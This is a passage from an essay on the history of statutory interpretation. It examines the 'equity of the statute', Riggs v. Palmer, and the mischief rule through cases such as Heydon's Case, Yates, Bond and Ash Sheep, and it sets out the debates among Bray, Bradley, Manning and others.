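Edelman, an Australian judge, argues that equity probably began as a principle of justice from outside the statute. In his view, judges who used it changed the effect of the words rather than discovering their meaning. Imagining the lawmaker limited what they could do, since they could not alter a statute in a way its maker would have thought inappropriate. Plowden gives this view some support when he praises judges for having "softened the severity of the text", but the praise fits only the cases where judges made exceptions.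 The judges who extended the Act of 1378 made it more severe for gaolers all over England. The court in Eyston v. Studd argued from what Parliament had wanted the statute in that case to prevent.

### The grandson who killed for his inheritance

A New York court used the test in a famous case three centuries later. In 1880 a farmer named Francis Palmer made a will that left small legacies to his two daughters and most of his property to his grandson Elmer, who lived with him and knew what was in the will. When Palmer showed signs of wanting to change it, Elmer, who was sixteen, poisoned him. Elmer went to prison for murder but still claimed the property, and the daughters sued to stop him.

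They lost in the first two courts. In *Preston v. Palmer* (1887), the New York Supreme Court suggested that the case might persuade lawmakers to disqualify heirs like Elmer. But the court said that since the legislature had not yet done so, "we cannot declare it".

The state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed this in 1889. Earl, writing for the majority in *Riggs v. Palmer*, admitted that the statutes on wills, read literally, gave the property to the murderer. He quoted the imagined-lawmaker test from Bacon's digest and asked whether the lawmakers would say that they had meant their general language to pass property to someone who had killed its owner to get it. He found such an intention "inconceivable".

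Earl also made an argument that did not depend on the lawmakers' intention. He held that the maxims of the common law could control the operation of any statute or contract, and under those maxims nobody may profit from his own wrong or acquire property by his own crime.

The two arguments are hard to reconcile. At first Earl treats the murdering heir as a case that the lawmakers would have provided for if they had thought of it and seen a need. Later he denies that they had overlooked it. He says that New York's lawmakers knew the civil law, the tradition descended from Roman law, which expressly disqualified such heirs, and that they left the rule out because they supposed that the common-law maxims were enough. If so, they had left no gap for a judge to fill by imagining a conversation with them. A sceptic could also reply that lawmakers who knew of the rule and did not enact it may not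 have wanted it.

Judge Gray dissented. In the passages quoted in the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, he argued that the legislature had set exactly how people could make, alter and revoke wills, and had left judges no room to add equitable considerations. He objected that taking the property from Elmer meant making "another will for the testator", perhaps in favour of people the testator would not have chosen, and added to the punishment that the criminal law had already imposed. On the punishment, Earl replied that the court took nothing from Elmer and only prevented him from acquiring property by his crime.

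Gray's worry about Palmer's choice of heirs was not strong on these facts. The will gave the daughters the property if Elmer survived his grandfather but died under age, unmarried and childless. Palmer had therefore chosen them as next in line, although he had a different event in mind.

His argument about the statute was better. The London barristers' chambers 6KBW points out that Gray, too, relied on a purpose. He thought the legislature had made strict rules for wills because experience had shown that they were the safest way to handle such serious acts. Plowden's test could therefore have helped either side, since he explained how to answer the question put to the lawmaker but not how to frame it. A lawmaker would surely say no if asked whether a grandson should inherit from the grandfather he had murdered. But he might also say no if asked whether judges should cancel gifts in a valid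 will for reasons that the statute did not mention.

Other judges were slow to follow *Riggs*. In *Deem v. Millikin* (1892), the Ohio Circuit Court could find no clearly stated principle in *Riggs* that justified the decision, and denied that the rule from Bacon's digest supported it. The passage Earl quoted does concern adding cases to a statute, whereas he needed to make an exception. But Plowden had offered the test for both purposes, so this fault in Earl's quotation does not defeat his argument.

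According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts, the decision is now a bedrock principle of New York law, although most American courts at first rejected it because they thought the judges had exceeded their powers. The society also reports that William Meyer, who published a book on the case in 2024, suggests the majority acted out of moral outrage because Elmer had served only four years for the murder. If Meyer is right, the majority attributed its own answer to the lawmakers. The lawmakers may still have given the same answer, since it is hard to picture a legislature voting the other way.

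### The limits on equity

Tudor lawyers proposed several limits on equity, but most of them did not always hold. The main one, according to Baker, was that equity could not go against express words that were clear and precise. Coke used a Latin maxim to the same effect in his report of a 1603 case. Yet Fleetwood told the House of Commons in 1571 that judges sometimes read statutes in a way directly contrary to their words. Justice Clench defended some freedom of this kind in 1591. Without it, he said, Parliament would have to pass "infinite statutes, one upon another", more than anyone could read in a lifetime. Coke recorded the remark in his notebook but left it out of his printed report.

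In 1583 a lawyer named Owen proposed distinguishing between general and specific words. Judges could extend words that were "general or indefinite", but if Parliament had confined an Act to a person, a time or a certain thing, they had to respect the restriction. This gives judges a sensible way to tell an example from a limit. It would also have stopped them from extending the Act of 1378 beyond the warden of the Fleet, an extension that was by then the classic illustration of equity.

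Lawyers also disputed whether judges could extend penal statutes by equity. Serjeant Saunders, a leading barrister, argued in one case of 1550 that they could not. In another case that year he argued that they sometimes could, and he repeated the argument in 1553, when the court disagreed with him. Barristers argue what their clients need, so his change of position shows only that both views were respectable. Coke went further than most. He concluded from earlier decisions that judges could interpret even the Treason Act of 1350 equitably, although the Act required them to refer doubtful cases to Parliament and the penalty for treason was death. In those decisions, judges had convicted accessories of levying war against the king, although the accessories had not carried out the main act themselves.

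Judges were firmer about statutes that raised revenue. In 1583 a court refused to extend the Statute of Wills of 1540 by equity because the statute cut down the common law and imposed a charge on inheritances. A year later, in Heydon's Case, Manwood denied that any such fixed principle existed. But in 1591 another court gave a second reason for reading the Statute of Wills literally. It took the explanatory Act of 1543 as a sign that Parliament wanted judges to keep to the wording.

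A detailed preamble also left judges less room to add cases or make exceptions, because they could hardly attribute one intention to Parliament when it had declared another. Nor could they use equity to save a provision that was incomprehensible or contradicted itself. When judges called such a provision "void", they meant that nobody could give it any sensible effect, not that they had the power to strike down Acts of Parliament.

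A lawyer still could not tell from this whether a court would use equity in his case. Edmund Anderson, the chief justice of the Common Pleas, complained in 1594 that the many decisions on the subject had established no rule for when judges should take a statute by equity. Blackstone later thought that no such rule was possible. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The History of Statutory Interpretation* (Blatt, 1985), that fixed rules would destroy the essence of equity, which depends on the circumstances of each case. But he also warned that equity without law would "make every judge a legislator", and he preferred law without equity, even though it might be harsh.

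### How often judges used it

Baker finds that Elizabethan judges used equity less often than the treatises of the period suggest. Only a few cases in Coke's notebooks from Elizabeth's reign explicitly mention the equity of a statute, and in some of those, such as the decisions on the Statute of Wills, the judges refused to use it. He accuses the treatise writers of "a degree of legerdemain", since the judges in their medieval examples had seldom used the word "equity".

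*The Equity of a Statute*, published in 1909, differs from Baker in reporting that counsel and judges often used the phrase in medieval cases. The cases it cites as evidence all date from the 1460s onwards, and St German's remark about how often lawyers spoke of equity dates from 1528. The phrase was evidently familiar by the late fifteenth century, but less so when judges first began to stretch the short statutes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Baker's complaint is mainly about how later writers described that earlier work, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to.

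In his view, Elizabethan examples are scarce because Tudor Acts were longer and more precise. After two or three centuries of argument, an Act of 1285 had gathered a body of learning that went beyond its words. Judges interpreting an Act of the 1580s were more likely to rely on the rules of grammar than on Aristotle.

Some celebrated examples of flexible reading involve very little equity. In 1598 the Court of Common Pleas considered a statute that allowed commissioners of sewers, who were responsible for drainage and flood defences, to act "according to their discretions". The commissioners had divided a tax unfairly. The judges held that discretion meant judgment according to reason and law, so the commissioners could not do whatever they liked. English courts still cite the case when they review official decisions. But the judges were choosing between meanings of a word in the statute,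 much as the barons did with "estate for life", and did not need to add a case or make an exception.

Judges in the Fleet cases kept the old extension because generations of lawyers had relied on it, so these cases are poor evidence of how an Elizabethan court would read a recent Act. Baker guesses that if Parliament had just passed an Act naming one gaoler, Elizabethan judges would have been as reluctant as modern ones to apply it to all other gaolers.

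## How the mischief is found and how it sets a statute's reach

Judges could not follow the reason for a statute unless they knew what had prompted it. The barons who decided Heydon's Case in 1584 might still have met people who remembered the monasteries' last leases, but nobody alive could tell them why Parliament had legislated about the Fleet in 1378. Lawyers have long disagreed about where a judge should look for the mischief and how far it should affect his reading of the words.

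### Evidence of the mischief

According to Bray, the mischief is something the lawmakers saw in the world outside their minds. Other people could see it too, so evidence of it does not have to come from the lawmakers.

A judge may need no evidence of the mischief while a statute is new. Courts can take "judicial notice" of a well-known fact, which means accepting it without proof. In *Smith v. Townsend* (1893), the US Supreme Court took notice that settlers in Kansas and Texas had wanted the Indian land between the two states, and that the government had struggled to keep them out. Bradley (2021) quotes this passage in *Getting into Mischief*, a reply to Bray, but thinks judges should hesitate to rely on their own knowledge, because people easily misjudge what caused a statute.

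As memories fade, judges turn to documents, and the obvious first source is the statute itself. James Dyer, chief justice of the Common Pleas for much of Elizabeth's reign, taught that a preamble was "a key to open the minds of the makers of the act". Modern American statutes sometimes include a list of findings that serves the same purpose. Bradley does not object to these, since the legislature enacted them with the rest of the statute.

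Some lawyers have argued that a judge should look for the mischief only in the statute's text. But Fleetwood warned in the sixteenth century that interpreters made mistakes when they tried to do this. Blackstone later gave an example that fits the warning. A law of Edward III forbade clergymen to purchase "provisions" at Rome. These were the pope's nominations to vacant posts in the Church, and Parliament wanted to curb his power, but a reader with only the text might conclude that Parliament was worried about imported food. Bray adds that a judge who claims to find the mischief in the text alone is still using what he knows about the world.

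A judge can look for the mischief outside the statute, in records of the public debate that preceded it, later histories of that debate, and official reports. For many years English courts refused to consider debates in Parliament, a practice called the Hansard rule after the official record of those debates. They still applied the mischief rule, but found the mischief in the government reports that had led to legislation. The two practices were consistent because the mischief is a fact about the world. A report on mining accidents is better evidence of how miners were dying than a minister's speech, which mainly shows what the minister hoped the bill would do.

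Judges who do read debates can use them for the same limited purpose. In *Ho Ah Kow v. Nunan* (1879), Justice Stephen Field considered a San Francisco ordinance that did not mention race, though everyone in the city knew it was meant to make Chinese men pay a large fine to avoid having their queues (long braids) cut off. Field held that the city supervisors' speeches could not explain the meaning of the ordinance's terms but could show the mischief the supervisors had wanted to remedy. He used this evidence to hold the ordinance invalid, so a judge can look for the mischief without approving of the remedy.

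Better sources do not settle every disagreement. Bradley imagines a basketball team that loses a series because it cannot stop the other side's star. The manager blames the defensive scheme, the coach thinks his players were outclassed, and the owner blames one defender for ignoring instructions. They all watched the same games. The manager then complains about the scheme on television, fires the coach and dies. An outsider would conclude that he fired the coach because of the scheme. In fact he fired him because two players he wanted had refused to join while the coach was there, and he had meant to keep the scheme.

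Bray accepts that people can see a mischief differently, but thinks the rule at least makes judges argue about it openly. A judge could also reply to Bradley that he needs to identify only the problem as the public understood it, since the public has to obey the statute. That answer is reasonable, but a judge who gives it can no longer be sure he is following the makers' actual reasons.

### Mischief and purpose

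Bray distinguishes mischief from purpose with the sentence "because of *a*, the statute *b*, so that *c*," where *a* is the mischief and *c* is the purpose. Sometimes *c* is only the removal of *a*, and then the distinction makes little difference. Often *c* is broader, and the judge has to infer it.

One of Bray's examples is an American statute on railroad taxes. States had been using property taxes to burden out-of-state railroads, so Congress enacted three provisions that protected railroads from worse treatment than commercial and industrial taxpayers in general. It added a fourth against "another tax that discriminates against a rail carrier", without specifying whom to compare the railroads with. The Supreme Court considered this provision in 2011 and 2015. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting both times, wanted to keep the comparison from the first three provisions because it matched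 the problem of "property taxes that soaked the railroads". The majority allowed comparisons with other taxpayers too.

Thomas's argument needed only *a*. Bray suggests that *c* would be the free flow of commerce between the states, which goes a step further, because a Congress with other aims could have responded to the same taxes. It might have wanted fair treatment for out-of-state companies or solvent railroads, and the history of the taxes does not show which aim it had. A judge who settled on free-flowing commerce would worry about any tax that put trains at a disadvantage to lorries, while one who settled on fairness to outsiders might accept such a tax if local railroads paid it too.

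Henry Hart and Albert Sacks took this further step openly in *The Legal Process*, their 1958 teaching materials. They told judges to start from the mischief and infer the statute's "general purpose" from it. Their approach became the standard form of purposivism, the view that judges should read a statute to advance the general aim they attribute to the legislature. Judges can easily confuse the mischief with the purpose. When Abbe Gluck and Richard Posner interviewed forty-two federal appeals judges, all but four mentioned purpose as a proper tool, but the judges described looking for "the mischief" or the problem behind the statute.

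Bradley doubts that the distinction between mischief and purpose is very useful. He gives the example of a man who changes his diet after a heart attack in the hope of living longer. The heart attack is an event and the longer life is an aim, but either would explain the new diet. If the man described the mischief more broadly, as a fear that his life would be cut short, it would be almost the same as the purpose. In Bradley's view, a judge who uses the mischief has to ask what a reasonable legislature would have meant to do about it, the kind of guesswork that critics dislike in purposivism.

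He is right that the mischief does not interpret a statute by itself, but it is easier to check than an aim. A doctor can confirm a heart attack, and a historian can find out what a state charged its railroads in a given year, but neither can look up how general an aim somebody had in mind. The distinction between mischief and aim is most useful when the judge describes the mischief as a particular event or practice, and less useful as the description gets more abstract.

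### Where general words stop

According to Bray, judges most often use the mischief as a reason to stop at one reading of general words when a broader or narrower one is possible. His opening example is *Nashville & K. R. Co. v. Davis* (1902), a Tennessee Supreme Court case about three geese worth $1.50. Wilkes, writing for the court, explained that the owner let the geese wander and a train killed them near a public crossing. The engineer had blown his whistle for the crossing, but nobody could prove that he had blown it for the geese. A statute required the crew to sound the alarm, put down the brakes and do everything possible to stop when an "animal or obstruction" appeared on the track. The owner had won in the lower court.

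The supreme court reversed the judgment. It conceded that a goose is an animal in the broadest sense, but thought that running one over would not derail a train. It also pointed out that snakes, frogs and fishing worms obstruct a track to some extent, and that the legislature had not contemplated delaying passengers for them. The danger of derailment gave the court a reason, which a dictionary could not, to draw the line somewhere between cows and geese.

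Derailment was only part of the mischief. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Geese and Trains* reprints the opinion, in which Wilkes stated that the legislature also meant to protect animals on the track. On that view the owner had a fair claim, since his geese were dead, so Wilkes needed another argument. He presumed that birds would use their wings to escape, but admitted that this was perhaps "a violent presumption" for a goose, which seemed too dignified to move for a train.

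The court later changed its account of the mischief. Green, in *Cincinnati, N. O. & T. P. R. v. Ford* (1917), still listed animals and other property on the track among the things the legislature wanted to protect. Chambliss, in *Howard & Herrin v. Nashville, C. & St. L. Ry. Co* (1925), said the main object was to protect human life, relying on the opening words of the original Act of 1855–56, "In order to prevent accidents upon railroads". He also rejected the argument about wings, because an animal in front of a train needs to move sideways, not upwards. His version explains the goose case better than Wilkes's did. But the court had described the mischief of one short provision in different ways within twenty-five years, which supports Bradley's point about how hard a mischief is to identify.

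Bradley also invents a history for the statute. Suppose cattle derail several trains, and legislators friendly to the freight companies propose that trains should stop for large animals. Members from farming districts want to protect only farm animals, because they regard deer as pests. A third group cares about all wildlife and will vote for the bill only if it covers "all animals". It gets that wording by promising its votes on something else. A judge who knew about the derailments would exclude the squirrel and so undo the bargain that got the bill passed.

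Nothing in the Tennessee opinions suggests that such a bargain took place, and a judge who knew of one could take it into account. But legislators do not usually leave a record of their bargains. The method is therefore limited, because a judge can learn what prompted a legislature to act without learning how far it decided to go.

Since the Middle Ages, lawyers have debated a Bologna law that forbids shedding blood in the municipal palace. A barber working there nicks a customer while shaving him. Bray suggests two mischiefs the law might have addressed. If there had been a spate of fights in the palace, the law was presumably about violence, and the barber has not broken it. If people believed that any spilt blood made the palace, and so the whole city, ritually unclean, the barber is as guilty as someone who stabs a man there. The text is the same in both cases, and the mischief can lead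 to the broader reading as easily as to the narrower one.

*Yates v. United States* (2015) raised the same kind of problem in a criminal statute. John Yates, a Florida fisherman, destroyed seventy-two undersized red grouper to get rid of evidence, and a jury convicted him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act provided for up to twenty years in prison for destroying "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also called *Yates v. United States*.

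Congress had passed the Act after a series of accounting frauds, most famously at the energy company Enron. The earlier law also had a gap, which the law firm Dorsey & Whitney's *SOX, the Destruction of Evidence And Dr. Seuss* describes. The provision that made it a crime to persuade somebody else to shred documents did not cover people who shredded documents themselves.

The Supreme Court threw out the conviction by five votes to four. It held that a "tangible object" in this provision is one "used to record or preserve information", in the words of SCOTUSblog's *Yates v. United States*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, whose opinion three other justices joined, thought that including fish would cut the provision loose from its "financial-fraud mooring". The mischief gave the Court a reason to narrow the provision, but the Court did not confine it to financial fraud, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard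 notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Sarbanes-Oxley's Document Destruction Provision*. A fisherman who wiped his computer to hide an illegal catch could still be guilty.

Ginsburg also relied on the surrounding words. The provision covered anyone who falsified an object or made a false entry in it, and The New York Times reports that she asked from the bench whether a person could do that to a fish. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan agreed that context matters but took "tangible object" in its ordinary sense. She pointed out that courts had already applied the provision to a corpse and a cement mixer. These examples are a difficulty for Ginsburg's reading, since the judges in those cases evidently did not think the provision was about records.

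Bray's clearest modern example is *Bond v. United States* (2014). Bond had used toxic household chemicals to injure a romantic rival, and prosecutors charged her under a 1998 statute implementing an international treaty on chemical weapons. Read literally, the statute's broad definition of "chemical weapon" covered what she had used. Chief Justice John Roberts began the Court's opinion with *Gassed*, John Singer Sargent's painting of soldiers after a gas attack in the First World War, and explained that such attacks had led to the treaty. The Court held that the statute did not reach Bond's conduct.

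The treaty's purpose would have helped her less. The countries that signed it wanted "to exclude completely the possibility" of chemical weapons being used, and a prosecutor could argue that an aim this broad allowed no exceptions. The gas attacks of the First World War give a judge a much firmer reason to leave a quarrel between neighbours or lovers to the ordinary law of assault.

### Preventing evasion

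Bray also uses the mischief to block clever evasions by reading a word slightly more broadly than usual. In *Ash Sheep Co. v. United States* (1920), a company had grazed sheep on tribal land without the tribe's consent. A federal statute imposed a penalty of one dollar per animal on anyone who drove "any stock of horses, mules, or cattle" onto such land to feed, and the company argued that sheep were not cattle.

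The Supreme Court found that people normally used "cattle" for cows but sometimes used it for livestock in general. It admitted that it might have hesitated to choose the broader sense if the statute had been new. It chose that sense because the lower courts and the Department of Justice had accepted it for about fifty years, and because grazing sheep was "plainly within the mischief". Bray takes this mischief to be the use of tribal land for grazing without consent, which intruded just as much when the animals were sheep. If the company had won, anyone could have avoided the penalty by grazing animals other than cows.

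Bray's account does not show that the company chose sheep to get around the statute. As in Heydon's Case, the court did not need to find an actual evasion, because it was enough that the narrow reading would have made evasion easy. The court also gave "cattle" a meaning the word could bear. The judges who extended the Act of 1378 went further, since no meaning of "the warden of the Fleet" includes the keeper of another prison.

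Bray wants judges to be modest when they use the rule this way. He quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1812 that a court should apply a rule to the case the legislature had described, not to another case that judges might "conjecture to be equally dangerous". Bray compares the judge's job to patching a hole, and admits that he cannot define more precisely when a patch becomes a rebuilding.

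Most of the article's examples are old, but Howard Wasserman proposed a modern one in his 2020 review of it for Jotwell. In the United States, a defendant sued in state court by someone from another state can often move the case to federal court, which is supposed to be free of local bias. The defendant generally cannot do so if any defendant "properly joined and served" is local. Congress included these words because plaintiffs were naming local defendants they had no intention of pursuing, or even serving, just to keep a case in state court. Defendants then began to exploit the wording through "snap removal", which means moving the case before the plaintiff has had time to serve anyone.

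Wasserman would read "properly served" to cover the whole period the rules allow for service, so that defendants would have to wait until it ended. This fits the mischief well, since failing to serve the local defendant does not show that the plaintiff named him only as a sham while there is still time to serve him. But it stretches the words further than the reading of "cattle" did, because people sometimes called sheep cattle, whereas a defendant who has not received the papers has not been served in any ordinary sense.

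### Whether the mischief can make a text ambiguous

A judge could consider the mischief only after finding the text ambiguous, or could keep it in mind from the start. Older treatises often took the first view, and American states have written both views into law. Pennsylvania allows its courts to consider the mischief when the words of a statute are "not explicit". Georgia tells its courts to keep the old law, the evil and the remedy in view whenever they interpret a statute.

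Bray argues for having the mischief in mind from the start. When someone opens a fridge and says there is no beer, a listener understands at once that they mean in the fridge. In the same way, he thinks, people read "animal" in a railway statute with the dangers of railways already in mind. By considering the mischief, a judge can therefore see that a word which looked clear has more than one possible scope, and can then use the mischief to help choose between them.

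Bradley allows the mischief only the second of these roles. He defends textualism, the view that the law is what a reasonable reader would take the enacted words to mean, even where that meaning fits the presumed aim badly. If the words are reasonably clear in their linguistic context and the statute's structure, he would stop there. If they are unclear, he would usually look at the rest of the statute and at related legislation before turning to the mischief. He fears that judges will otherwise find ambiguity wherever they dislike a result.

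Bradley's best evidence is *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892), which Bray thinks the Supreme Court got wrong. A church had hired a minister from abroad, although a statute forbade bringing in foreigners under contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The Court identified the mischief as an influx of cheap manual labour and held that the statute did not apply to the minister. Bray replies that the words were so clear that Congress must have gone further than the mischief required. Bradley asks why "labor or service of any kind" is clear when "tangible object" and "chemical weapon" are not. Bray concedes that he has no general rule for telling the difference.

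A partial answer is that legislators who add "of any kind" show that they want a broad rule, whereas "tangible object" came at the end of a list of papers. This distinction helps explain *Yates* but not *Bond*, where the drafters deliberately wrote a sweeping definition. Justice Antonin Scalia, who rejected the mischief rule altogether, found that definition plain.

Bradley's approach is also difficult in practice, because a judge who knows why a statute was passed cannot easily forget it while deciding whether the words are clear. The approach is more realistic for an old statute, whose mischief the judge has to look up. It might also have changed the result in Heydon's Case, since a judge who began with the technical sense of "estate for life" would have found the phrase unambiguous.

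### Old statutes and statutes without a mischief

Bray thinks that a new statute's mischief is about as likely to suggest a broad reading as a narrow one, but that the narrow reading becomes more common as the statute ages. The mischief is fixed at enactment, while the statute's general words may fit later situations that have nothing to do with the old problem. A judge who uses the mischief will then tend to leave the new problem to the legislature. Judges did almost the opposite with the Act of 1378, which they kept extending for generations by means of its equity.

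Tennessee's railway statute became narrower for another reason. In the 1890s the state's supreme court had treated it as covering dogs. Chambliss later decided a case about a foxhound that had followed a scent along the track and refused to give way to a passenger train. Its owners wanted $1,000. Chambliss reasoned that even a small animal could derail an early train, when rails were light and cars were made of wood, but that modern trains were so heavy that a dog was no more of an obstruction than a goose. Because fewer animals could now cause the same mischief, the statute covered fewer of them.

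The chief justice agreed with the result only because a later Act, passed in 1891, dealt separately with "stock", a word that does not include dogs. Age does not always narrow a statute. In *Ash Sheep*, fifty years of official practice helped preserve a broad reading that the Court might not have adopted for a new law.

Some statutes have no mischief to find because they aim to create a benefit, though whether a statute does one or the other can depend on who is describing it. Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and critic of Blackstone, gave the example of Acts that offered rewards for a way to find longitude at sea. He thought it "rather harsh" to call the lack of a discovery a mischief when Parliament was trying to obtain a benefit. A sailor might have called it a mischief, since ships were wrecked because their crews did not know where they were.

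The method is also hard to apply to some other statutes, for less philosophical reasons. A provision may exist only to make another provision work. A very large statute, such as the American health-care reform of 2010, may respond to so many problems that any description of its mischief is as vague as a general purpose. Legislators may disagree completely about what the problem is and agree only to let an agency decide. Bradley warns that a judge who expects every statute to have a mischief may attribute one to a statute that has none.

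Coke may have noticed the difficulty. His manuscript note of Heydon's Case has only the word "mischief", but the printed report has "mischief and defect". Baker suggested to Bray that Coke might have added "defect" to allow for statutes without a mischief. The law can be defective even if nobody has done anything wrong. For instance, it may offer no reward for a useful discovery.

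## What "the intent of the makers" meant, and the case against relying on it

Tudor judges looked for the mischief because they believed it would reveal the intent of the makers. Lawyers have used that phrase, or its modern equivalents, for four different things: the memories of people who helped make a statute, an intention that readers construct from its text and background, the aims of an imagined reasonable legislature, and a public problem that people could see without knowing what anyone was thinking. Critics of the old doctrines often consider only one of these.

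### What a judge could be right or wrong about

"The intent of the makers" originally meant what the people who made the statute actually had in mind. According to Baker, lawyers at first thought that a judge could consult the judges and lawyers who had sat in the Parliament that passed the statute, much as the judge in Aumeye's Case relied on his own memory in 1305. Such a witness could be right or wrong, since he either did or did not have a certain kind of tenant in mind when he approved a clause. But he could speak only for himself, and after he died nobody could consult him. Broke, a senior barrister, pointed out in 1519 that nobody could know what the makers of an old statute had intended, and Saunders made the same point in 1553.

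Fleetwood thought the difficulty began as soon as Parliament acted, because a statute never had a single author: "so many statute-makers, so many minds". Baker concludes that the makers' intention was "a constructive or imaginary intention", which judges worked out for themselves. He thinks that the only reliable evidence of what a group jointly meant is the wording they agreed on, and that English courts were therefore right not to consult parliamentary debates.

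The fiction still constrained judges. A judge who had to present his ruling as Parliament's intention could not easily contradict a preamble, and he could still be plainly wrong about the wording or the earlier law. But if nobody in Parliament had thought about the case before him, there was no actual intention for his answer to match. Plowden's test, in which the judge questions an imagined lawmaker, instead predicts what the makers would have said, and a judge can hardly ever check whether that prediction is true.

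Modern scholars still argue about whether a legislature can have an intention. Max Radin, an American law professor, thought in 1930 that the chances of several hundred legislators having exactly the same situations in mind were "infinitesimally small". The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that legislators normally share at least the intention that the text should become law and that people should understand it as their legal culture understands such texts. Nelson (2005), in *A Response to Professor Manning*, thinks they sometimes share more. He imagines legislators who are split over which of three programmes to fund, and who compromise by voting half the money to one and a quarter to each of the others. They disagree about policy, but they may all understand the words of the compromise in the same way. On this view, legislators sometimes share intentions, but judges mostly cannot discover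 them.

Hart and Sacks avoided the problem of what real legislators had in mind by asking about an imaginary legislature. In the passages of *The Legal Process* that Bray quotes, they told a judge to put himself in the legislature's position and assume that it consisted of "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". He should then ask why such people would have replaced the old law with the new one. To answer, he infers a general purpose from cases that the statute plainly covers and reasons by analogy to the disputed case. If important choices remain, he makes them by "creative elaboration" of the statute's principles. For Tennessee's railway statute, he might start with a cow on the track, infer that the legislature wanted to prevent derailments, and then ask whether a goose poses a similar enough risk.

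No such legislature ever existed, so a judge cannot be factually wrong about its aims, though he can reason about them badly. Evidence that the real legislators were careless, or voted to please a donor, would not change his conclusion. The method may help judges keep the law coherent, but it is a poor way to discover what any real legislator wanted.

The mischief, as Bray defines it, is a fact about the world. It need not have happened yet, because a legislature might act in spring to prevent trouble it expects the following winter. A historian can find out whether debtors were leaving the Fleet in the 1370s and whether people complained about it. It is harder to establish that this complaint moved Parliament, since that is again a question about motives. Even so, only the witness's memory and the public problem exist independently of the judge's reasoning, and only the public problem can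 still be investigated after the makers have died.

### Every judge a legislator

Blackstone warned that equity without law would "make every judge a legislator". In a passage that Blatt quotes, he explained that the courts would then have almost as many rules "as there are differences of capacity and sentiment in the human mind". He therefore worried about both unpredictability and judges taking over Parliament's work.

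He had some reason to worry. Basile (2026), in *Old Textualism, New Juristocracy*, quotes the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that English courts never formally refused to apply a law, but used flexible interpretation to "evade" laws they thought unfair. Everyone can see when a judge openly defies Parliament, but if he attributes his own view to the makers, Parliament may not notice that he has changed its Act.

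Blackstone still wanted judges to use equity. He took his definition of it from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who thought somebody must have the power to make exceptions that the legislator would have made if he had foreseen the circumstances. Blackstone also wrote that when general words produced an unreasonable side effect, judges were "in decency to conclude" that Parliament had not foreseen it.

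Blackstone also did not attach his warning to the mischief rule. Bray points out that he discussed the rule in a different part of the *Commentaries*, as a routine way to read remedial statutes. The warning came at the end of his discussion of the Court of Chancery, where he argued that the common-law courts used equity too. The mischief rule would not have suited that argument, because a judge applying it looks back to one particular problem, whereas a judge following a statute's "reason and spirit" can easily move on to new ones. Blackstone's warning therefore counts heavily against open-ended equity but much less against the mischief rule.

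Defenders of equity can also reply that judges have to make some law however closely they stick to the words. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *The Interpretation of Statutes* (1969), a joint report by the official bodies that advise on law reform in Great Britain, gives an example from 1943. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether a house was unfit for habitation because the window in one of its two bedrooms had a defective sash cord. Nobody could settle that by studying the word "unfit". Parliament had in effect left the judges a small creative role, and the commissioners thought that the general policy of the statute should guide them in it. This reply works well for vague words, but it does not justify extending an Act about the warden of the Fleet to every other gaoler, since the word "Fleet" was clear.

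### Separated powers and legislative bargains

The American legal scholar John Manning made a constitutional case against the doctrine in *Textualism and the Equity of the Statute* (2001). The equity of the statute grew up in an England where the same men might help make a law and later interpret it, so it could seem natural for judges to complete the legislature's work. Manning argued that the doctrine does not suit the United States, whose constitution gives lawmaking to Congress and only "judicial power" to the federal courts. On his reading of the history, as Basile summarises it, most early American authorities thought judicial power did not include an equitable power to bring statutes into line with their purposes.

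William Eskridge, another American scholar, answered him the same year in *All About Words*, a study of the period from 1776 to 1806. Eskridge argued that equitable interpretation was central to how early American judges read statutes. If so, the Constitution's first readers had little reason to think that the phrase "judicial power" ruled out equitable interpretation. The historian Farah Peterson has since taken a similar view.

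Basile finds that between the 1830s and the 1850s, well after the founding of the United States, lawyers first published theories that put the clear meaning of the enacted text ahead of everything else. The leading writers included Fortunatus Dwarris in Britain and Theodore Sedgwick in New York, who belonged to a generation that wanted to modernise the law in an age of railways and telegraphs. They admitted that older authorities supported both sides of the dispute.

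They also wanted judges to have more power. Sedgwick strongly supported judicial review, the power of courts to refuse to apply unconstitutional laws, at a time when American courts rarely used it. He and his allies offered their rules of interpretation as proof that judges could use this power objectively. This history is awkward for modern textualists, who usually defend close attention to the text as a restraint on judges, because some pioneers of that approach had nearly the opposite aim.

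If Basile's dates are right, Manning cannot easily claim that the founders had already replaced equity with something like modern textualism. But the dates do not prove that the judges Eskridge describes were right to use equity, and a constitution that separates powers might give good reasons for abandoning a practice its first judges inherited from England. Manning can still argue from constitutional structure, though with less support from early practice than he wanted.

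Manning's other argument, in *The Absurdity Doctrine* (2003), is that the exact wording of a statute may have been essential to its passage for reasons that outsiders cannot know. A judge who adjusts the wording to fit the statute's reason may undo the compromise that got it enacted, as the judge would in Bradley's invented story about trains and squirrels.

Nelson notices that this argument assumes there are real bargains for judges to protect. A textualist who relies on it cannot also claim that legislatures have no shared intentions beyond passing a text. Once both sides accept that the bargains exist, they are disagreeing about which method is more likely to preserve them, and Nelson thinks it could well be textualism. Bray argues that the mischief rule protects legislators too, because it gives them some assurance that judges will not later treat a decision about one problem as a decision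 about a different one.

Manning's point seems strongest where a statute shows signs of bargaining, such as a detailed list or a proviso, because somebody probably fought for those details. It is weaker for a single general word like "animal", which legislators may have chosen without imagining the odd cases. Owen had made a similar distinction between general and specific words in 1583.

### Laws that reach beyond the principal evil

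Joseph Oncale worked on an offshore oil rig, where he said male colleagues sexually harassed him. He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of sex. Congress had not been mainly worried about men harassing other men, but the Supreme Court held in *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998) that Title VII could apply. Scalia wrote for the Court that prohibitions "often go beyond the principal evil to cover reasonably comparable evils", and that people are governed by the provisions of their laws rather than the principal concerns of their legislators.

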